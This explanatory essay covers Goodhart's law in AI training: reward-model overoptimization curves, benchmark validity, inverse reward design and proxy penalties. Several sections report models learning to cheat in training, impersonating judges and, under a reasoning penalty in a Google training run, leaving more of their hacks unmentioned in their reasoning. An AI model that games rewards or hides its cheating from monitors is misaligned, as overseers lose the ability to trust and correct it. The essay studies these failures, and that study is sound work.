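1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, scored pairs of answers and always preferred the one with the higher score. This produced 100,000 comparisons.
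2. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models on the comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimized a language model's answers against each proxy and recorded the gold score along the way.

They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The drift this causes has a simple formula. Rank all possible answers from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, by proxy score. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, while the best of n falls at rank u with probability density nu^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the answers kept gives

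KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Keeping the best of 4 answers produces a KL divergence of 0.64 nats from the original model, compared with 3.2 nats for the best of 64 and about 10 for the best of 60,000. Because the divergence grows so slowly with n, best-of-n is a mild form of optimization.

In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, although the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of KL, the curves that fitted were

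best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here R is the gain in gold score, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy (this β is unrelated to the drift penalty). The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the gain would peak at 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers, and fall to zero at 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results when they later tested it up to n = 60,000.

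Larger proxies could be optimized further before the gold score fell. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model made little difference to the gap between proxy and gold scores, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. At any given KL, the gold score was the same with or without the drift penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

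Well-behaved random error would have slowed the rise in the gold score without reversing it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to extremal effects, in which the proxy scores answers unlike any it was trained on. A similar decline would occur if a reward model were trained on short answers, among which the longer ones were better, and the assistant then started writing pages.

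Within the experiment, the gold score is correct by definition, just as the mass of the prototype kilogram was. This made the decline measurable but left out any difference between what judges choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model that copied those judges would have given the hand a top score. Gao and colleagues also expected the curves to fail for systems that could deliberately manipulate the proxy, which their own systems were too weak to do.

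Later work has extended the curves. Some training methods adjust the assistant directly from people's comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. The decline can therefore occur with only a fixed set of comparisons and no explicit score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies built on models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They derived a law relating performance to the drift and the amount of preference data, which accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. But their gold standard was still a model, so these results show how a proxy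 departs from that model without measuring how well the model matches what people want.

### A penalty that changed the evidence

*Reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task in the intended way, is easy to produce. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, researchers trained two openly available models, GPT-OSS and Kimi, in settings that rewarded cheating, and both learned to cheat reliably. The cheating only partly carried over to new tasks, and the researchers saw essentially no other misbehaviour. GPT-OSS usually wrote something like "let's cheat" in its reasoning before it cheated, but Kimi did not. Measuring cheating by searching the models' reasoning for such phrases would therefore have detected it in GPT-OSS but missed it in Kimi.

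Developers can have a monitor read the model's work during training and deduct points for cheating. However, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains that monitors make mistakes, and training with the penalty rewards any cheating they miss. A monitor that works well early in training may miss cheating later. Models have learned to cheat too subtly for a judge to notice, and even to trick judges by impersonating them.

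Google found out by accident what such a penalty can do to a model's written reasoning, the working that a model writes before its answer. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty meant for shortcuts also reached the reasoning. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

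| | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking in the solutions, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, although the first figure alone would have suggested that hacking had fallen by more than half. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The steep fall in hacking-related words would then come mostly from the model using fewer of them for each hack.

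In a similar run, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant after Google hid the reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. However, the run was small and not part of any production model, and the count of silent hacks depends on Google's own signs of hacking, which may miss some. Before the penalty, the reasoning was a useful if imperfect indicator of what the model was doing. Campbell had seen achievement tests lose their value in the same way once contractors were paid by the results. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

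### What AI benchmarks measure

Developers also use benchmarks to choose between designs. They may never train on a benchmark directly, but keeping the designs that score well on it is another way of optimizing it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models and record what each set out to measure, how, and with what evidence. GSM8K, for instance, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It consists of school word problems, and a model gets credit only if its final answer exactly matches the correct one.

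Of the articles that introduced the benchmarks, 78.2 per cent defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, such as those of "harmlessness". About three in five benchmarks therefore had a contested definition or none. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles gave evidence of construct validity, 35.2 per cent compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures are somewhat rough, because reviewers who coded the same articles agreed only moderately (.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

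Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME problems would not predict how well it handles the same mathematics with larger numbers. This matters to someone using the questions to test a model, although a teacher setting the exam had no reason to care about it.

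Hanna Wallach and colleagues (2025) propose separating four things that a benchmark's name often conflates. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) summarizes them as the background concept, with all the meanings people give it; the systematized concept, a definition chosen for one purpose; the instrument; and the measurements it yields. For example, an engineer may ask about a model's "mathematical ability" to learn whether it will get sums right in an application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare it with human thinking. They need different definitions, and perhaps different tests. The strict operationalist reading recognizes only the instrument and its results. The four-part scheme also lets developers look for faults in the definition, because a test can match its definition perfectly while the definition is wrong for the purpose.

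Branford and Kraft conclude that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". That goes further than the review supports, since a test can be valid even if its designers never showed it. Researchers can check validity by comparing tests with one another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts Campbell and Fiske's methods of convergent and discriminant validity to 56 benchmarks. But such comparisons are reliable only if nobody has interfered with the scores. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the published results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks.

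### Perplexity as a limit on capability

A single measurement could also stand in for something much broader than mathematical ability, such as a model's overall capability. One candidate is *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that actually came next, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i).

Better predictors have lower perplexity. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, the same as a uniform guess among four words.

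Suppose AI laboratories wanted to limit how capable their models become, and agreed that no model's perplexity should fall below a certain figure. Perplexity is attractive in practice because laboratories can compute it without human judges and can use it to detect small improvements even after models have solved every problem on an ordinary benchmark.

One objection is that a model may have abilities that its perplexity does not reflect. This makes sense only if capability is more than perplexity. If the agreement defined capability as perplexity, two models that predict text equally well would be equally capable, even if only one could run a software project.

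The limit would also give laboratories a reason to manipulate the figure. Unlike with a benchmark, a laboratory would want its model to look less capable than it is. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a laboratory could use it to gain ability while staying within the limit. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so figures for different texts are not directly comparable. If the laboratories agreed on a common text, a laboratory close to the limit could leave similar material out of its training data, which would raise its model's measured perplexity and might reduce the model's ability elsewhere only slightly.

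## Whether a measurement should define an AI objective or count as evidence about it

People can criticize a perplexity limit only if they think capability is more than perplexity, and the same problem arises for any objective defined by a measurement.

Steiner, in *Goodhart: Endgame*, imagines trainers who reward dolphins for each piece of litter they bring up from a pool, and dolphins who learn to tear the litter into smaller pieces. Suppose the pool contains ten plastic bags. One dolphin brings up all ten and earns ten fish. Another tears four bags into ten pieces each, brings up the 40 pieces and leaves six bags in the water. Someone who holds the strict reading has to reason as follows:

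1. In a Goodhart failure, the proxy is high and the target is poor.
2. The measurement defines the target, so "cleaning the pool" means bringing up pieces.
3. The second dolphin brought up 40 pieces and the first brought up ten, so the second cleaned the pool four times as well.

If a measurement defines the objective, the proxy and the target are the same quantity, so the proxy can't be high while the target is poorly met. A strict operationalist therefore cannot describe this failure. This is Gillies's point about validity, applied to goals. Descriptions of the failure usually assume two quantities. Manheim and Garrabrant, for instance, describe people using a metric until further optimization is "ineffective or harmful", and the harm must be to something other than the metric, which may still be rising. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*,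 write that it is often appropriate to treat a reward function as a proxy for the true objective "rather than as its definition".

As with a reward model, training is the same whether the trainers treat the rule as defining the objective or as evidence about it. The distinction matters afterwards, when they have to decide whether the rule needs changing.

### Redescribing the failure as two measurements

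A strict operationalist can reply that there were two measurements. The trainers counted pieces, and they could also inspect the pool and count the bags still in it. The second dolphin did well on the first measurement and badly on the second. The operationalist can describe everything that happened this way, without mentioning a hidden target. The same is true of Gao and colleagues' experiment, which compared a proxy score with a gold score.

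This is adequate as a record of events, but it treats the two measurements alike, while the trainers would keep the inspection and change the rule about fish. The operationalist may say that the trainers simply prefer a good inspection result. Suppose, then, that a dolphin pushes the bags under a rock where the inspector can't see them. The trainers now have the result they were said to want, but they would still be annoyed if they found the bags. The operationalist can add lifting the rocks as a third measurement, but has no reason to think of it until the trainers' preferences change again, whereas someone who treats the inspection as evidence about litter has a reason to lift the rocks from the start.

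The inspection is the better guide because its result depends on the litter left in the water, however the dolphins behave. It is also harder to pass without doing the work. Steiner applies this idea to AI by recommending evaluations that are harder for a system to fake than to pass honestly. Such evaluations work, though slowly, as long as people understand what the system is doing, but fail dramatically when people don't.

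The operationalist could also answer that the inspection predicts many other results, such as the smell of the water and the health of the dolphins, while the count of pieces predicts few. This is a good reason to prefer the inspection, and it doesn't require a hidden quantity. But it makes "clean" depend on a network of results, as Cronbach and Meehl proposed for constructs, so the operationalist has to give up the idea that one operation defines the concept.

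### Whether people have one set of values to miss

Anyone who looks at the pool can tell what the trainers wanted. Steiner, in *Reducing Goodhart*, the series of posts that ends with the dolphins, questions whether what people want is as clear in harder cases. The usual account of Goodhart's law compares a proxy with people's true values, but people are physical systems, and inferring a person's values requires first choosing a way to model that person. Steiner argues that even someone who knew the exact state of the person's brain might find several models acceptable, and that none of them has to be the one true model.

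Suppose a woman says she wants to finish her novel but plays computer games most evenings. In one model, she wants to write but lacks willpower. In another, she wants to relax and likes to think of herself as a writer. Both models predict what she will do tonight, and both imply that an AI assistant would help her by dealing with her email. But an assistant that locked away her games for a year would help her under the first model and harm her under the second.

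Steiner calls the usual account "Absolute Goodhart" and proposes "Relative Goodhart", which compares each model of a person's values only with other models. Under Relative Goodhart, a Goodhart failure occurs when optimizing for one model leads to a state that scores badly under other reasonable models. An AI system can also fail by settling disagreements between models in a way people dislike, or by bringing about a world where it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences.

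Like the operationalist's reply, this compares measurements with one another, but Steiner also offers a way to choose between them. People have *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about how others should interpret them, and Steiner proposes that a system should use the models that people would want it to use. Steiner accepts that this method is self-referential, because the system would have to model people to learn their meta-preferences.

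The difficulty of choosing a model does not show that no model is the true one. Steiner makes the stronger claim that full knowledge of the brain would leave the choice open. This is plausible for the woman with the novel but hard to establish in general. Even if it is true, it doesn't support the strict reading. Under any reasonable model of the trainers, the torn bags are a failure, and that judgement requires a standard other than the number of pieces.

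The mathematical results on proxy failure also don't require a single, exact set of values. Neth proves that if Minimal Balance holds for one true-value function, it holds for any other with the same best states. Actual Balance still holds if the new function ranks the states in the same order. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Compactness is more demanding, since it allows only changes to the zero point and the size of the unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

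Neth adds that the ranking need not be complete, so it could consist only of the comparisons on which all reasonable models agree. In Neth's example, going from 3 units each of happiness and beauty to 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty is a loss even for someone who gives happiness twice the weight of beauty. It is a gain only for someone who gives happiness more than about 2.4 times the weight. People can therefore disagree quite widely about values and still agree that a proxy has failed. A partial ranking does not help when reasonable models rank the outcomes in opposite orders, as they do for the woman's games.

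### The case for a measured objective

Trainers can't tell from the objective "keep the pool clean" when to give a dolphin a fish. They can if the rule is to give a fish for each piece of litter, and an outsider can check whether they followed it. When the dolphins start tearing up bags to get more fish, the trainers can also see which part of the rule to change. Vague objectives can fail just as badly, and the cause is harder to find.

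Chang's defence of operationalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this use of measurement. Chang compares Bridgman's project to "conceptual engineering", in which people deliberately design concepts for a purpose, and takes the operationalist's purpose to be making concepts as empirically meaningful as circumstances permit. A designed concept can still be a bad one, and in 1950 Carnap proposed judging a redefined concept by its similarity to existing usage, its exactness, its usefulness in stating general laws, and its simplicity. As a definition of a clean pool, "pieces brought up" is exact and simple but too far from what people mean by the term.

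A moderate operationalist can also define a concept by a test temporarily, out of caution. A psychologist who has written a set of puzzles but doesn't know what produces the scores might define intelligence as the score until she learns more, without denying that something produces the scores. Feest's defence differs slightly, because she reads the early operationists as already treating their tests as signs of something else. Either approach encourages accurate reporting. A developer would report that an assistant's answers now score higher on a particular rubric, rather than that the assistant has become more helpful. However, while the psychologist defines intelligence as the score, she can ask whether the scores are repeatable but not whether they measure intelligence accurately.

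Developers can also use Bridgman's test, under which a construct such as stress is real if physically different operations can detect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he denied that the electric field was real, because it could be detected only through the force and charge that defined it. "Helpfulness" that appears only in a reward model's score fails the same test. If users who get higher-scoring answers also finish their work sooner and make fewer corrections, the developer has some reason to think that the score measures something real.

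### When an optimizer chooses the conditions

A psychologist's temporary definition may stand for years without making the test less accurate. AI training, however, continually pushes the system toward higher scores, and some ways of raising the score change the conditions under which developers checked the measure. Since a correlation cannot show whether the measure will still work after such changes, the conference talk *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* proposes studying the question with causal models of feedback systems, such as James Watt's governor, which adjusted an engine's steam supply.

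The hunger experiments might seem to weaken this contrast with science. Psychologists also changed the conditions, by damaging rats' brains and starving them, and their measures of hunger stopped agreeing with each other even though nobody was optimizing for those measures.

But Miller and his colleagues chose the brain damage to find out whether several measures of hunger would change together, not because it produced the highest score. If someone had instead tried thousands of operations to produce the hungriest possible rat, keeping whichever made rats eat most, they could easily have arrived at the same brain damage and counted it as a success. Selecting for food eaten would have favored cases like the one Miller's group came across, in which the measure fails, even though the experimenter wasn't looking for them.

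The experiments therefore weaken the contrast but don't remove it. They also suggest that developers should keep some measures out of training and compare them with the ones used in it, as Miller's group compared the weighted lid and the quinine with free eating. This helps only as long as developers don't use the held-out measures to choose between systems.

### Inferring what the designer meant

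Another approach is to make the AI system itself treat its objective as evidence. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a robot should regard the reward function its designer writes as an observation about what the designer wants, "rather than the definition". They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

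P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". V is the true reward that a robot would earn on average, in the training environment, by following the stated reward. The number β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to find the posterior, which is the probability of each possible true reward given the stated one:

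P(true reward | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | true reward) × P(true reward).

Suppose a robot has to reach a target with the smallest total penalty, and crossing a square of dirt carries a penalty of 1. The penalty for a square of grass is 5 if the designer cares about grass and 1 if she doesn't. For a square of lava, it is either 10 or 0. There are therefore four possible true rewards, which the robot initially considers equally likely. The designer can write any of the four.

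1. The training map has no lava. The robot can take a path of six dirt squares or a shortcut across two squares of grass.
2. The designer writes a reward in which grass costs 5 and lava costs 0, because she hasn't thought about lava. A robot following it takes the path, which costs 6 instead of 10.
3. If she really cares about grass, this was a good reward to write. If she doesn't, it was a poor one, because the shortcut would have cost only 2.
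4. The true cost of lava makes no difference to either comparison, since no route on the map crosses any.

With β equal to 1, the posterior is:

| | Lava costs 0 | Lava costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Grass costs 5 | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| Grass costs 1 | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The robot now assigns a 98 per cent probability to the designer caring about grass. It has learned nothing about lava, although the stated reward gave lava an exact penalty. Similarly, Carnap's reduction sentences did not determine whether something was soluble if nobody had put it in water.

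On a new map, the robot can cross two squares of dirt and one of lava, or take a detour over eight squares of dirt. If it follows the stated reward literally, it crosses the lava, because that reward gives the route a penalty of only 2. If it averages over the posterior, it still crosses the lava, because the expected penalty is 2 + 5 = 7, compared with 8 for the detour. So accounting for uncertainty about the reward does not by itself keep the robot out of the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot plan for the worst case among rewards sampled from the posterior. Here the worst-case penalty for the lava route is 12, so the robot takes the detour.

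The tests of the method used small grid maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that took the stated reward literally. In one version, each robot had two sensors whose readings matched for every kind of terrain in training, but for lava one sensor gave the reading for the target and the other gave the reading for grass. The robot that used the method went to the real target, where the readings matched.

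In a more realistic version, the robot had no label for lava and received only 50 numbers describing each square. The method still worked well when the designer's reward depended directly on those numbers. Every method did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the known terrains, partly because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

### Limits of inferring the reward

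Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that plans for the worst also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. Its choices can also depend on an arbitrary zero point. If a designer describes the options so that one of them scores zero under every possible reward, the robot will choose it unless another option scores higher under all of them. The researchers found that comparing each route with what the robot would typically have met in training worked best.

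The method also needs a prior that includes the true reward or something close to it. If all four possibilities had put no penalty on lava, no calculation would have given the robot a reason to avoid it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used only linear rewards, which add up a fixed value for each feature. The method in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) works with any set of possible rewards for which a computer can approximate the posterior, but someone still has to choose the set. Steiner would question the calculation itself, since it treats one possible reward as the true one and the rest as mistakes.

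Evidence from several environments can help. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and the robot combines them into one posterior over the true reward. If one environment contained lava, the reward written for it would give the robot evidence about the true reward for lava. Combining the rewards this way assumes that, given the true reward, the designer's choice for one environment does not affect the choice for another. If the designer forgets the same thing every time, this assumption fails, and the robot will count one oversight as several independent pieces of evidence.

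Marklund and colleagues also treat the true reward as unknown, but they assume that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the agent's environment, so their designers cannot fit the proxy to that environment. In inverse reward design, by contrast, the robot learns from the proxy because the designer fitted it to the training environment.

### Several reward models at once

Developers can also train several reward models and look for answers that do well on all of them. This is known as an *ensemble*. The invented scores below show how the result depends on the way developers combine the models:

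| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 5 |
| Garbled | 14 | 3 | 2 | 6.3 | 2 |
| Wrong but confident | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7.7 | 7 |

The garbled answer ranks first under Model 1 alone. It still ranks above the correct answer when the three models' scores are averaged, but it ranks last when each answer is judged by its lowest score. The confident but wrong answer ranks first under both methods because all three models score it too highly.

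Adding more models does not remove an error they all share, just as adding questionnaires did not remove people's wish to look good. Suppose each model's score is the sum of an answer's real value, the shared error and the model's own error. These are independent and normally distributed around zero, and the shared error has half the variance of the real value. Among answers with a high average score, the expected shared error is then half the expected real value, whether the developers use one model or a thousand.

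Developers can use disagreement between the models to detect errors that only some of them make, but not errors they all share. If training avoids answers on which the models disagree, the top answers will increasingly be either good or overrated by every model. Agreement is then weaker evidence of quality than it was before training. Models are likely to share errors if they learned from the same judges or started from the same language model, so using different judges and different kinds of data should help more than adding copies. Neth notes that even a whole set of proxies can miss something important if nobody can measure it.

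### Staying where the proxy was checked

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy relative to a *base policy*, an existing way of choosing actions, such as ordinary human driving. The base policy represents the conditions in which a designer first finds the proxy useful. A reward function counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

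For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. But in a traffic simulator, self-driving cars trained to raise average speed blocked the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The definition of reward hacking excludes cases in which the reward was never a reasonable proxy. Maximizing the exact opposite of the true reward, for instance, would have terrible results but would not be reward hacking.

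Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on how badly a correlated proxy can mislead:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the rewards that policy receives. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new behaviour has moved from the base policy. If r is 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation, the true gain is at least 0.35 when χ² is 1.44. When χ² is 4, the lower limit is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

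The formula suggests training a system to raise the proxy with a penalty based on χ². This differs in two ways from the usual KL penalty on a language model:

- *It penalizes rare situations much more.* Suppose a system spends half its time in a situation that takes up 1 per cent of the base policy's time. The KL divergence is about 1.6 nats and χ² is about 24. If the situation takes up only 0.01 per cent of the base policy's time, KL rises to 3.9 but χ² rises to about 2,500.
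- *It compares the situations a system reaches as well as its actions.* A system that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time differs little from the base policy in its actions, but the patient's blood sugar may end up far outside the healthy range.

The second difference disappears for chatbots that give a single answer. Laidlaw and colleagues tried the penalties in several settings. Their pandemic proxy left out the political downside of restrictions, and their blood-sugar proxy put the cost of insulin ahead of health. The table gives the median true reward from five runs, and higher is better.

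| | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Optimizing the proxy without a penalty produced a policy much worse than the base policy in every case. The χ² penalty prevented this and improved on the base policy, greatly for blood sugar but only slightly for the pandemic. Its advantage over the KL penalty was small for the chatbot.

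These results show each penalty at its best strength, judged by the true reward, which a developer would not normally have. Calculating the formula's recommended strength requires r, so someone must first measure the target under the base policy. The theorem also does not guarantee that the system can improve, and it gives no guarantee about actions that the base policy never takes, some of which may be better than anything it does.

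In the chatbot test, the "true" reward was the score of a larger reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a chatbot directly on that score because they had found that a system could hack it with enough optimization. If the score had defined a good answer, a higher score would always have meant a better answer, and no system could have hacked it.
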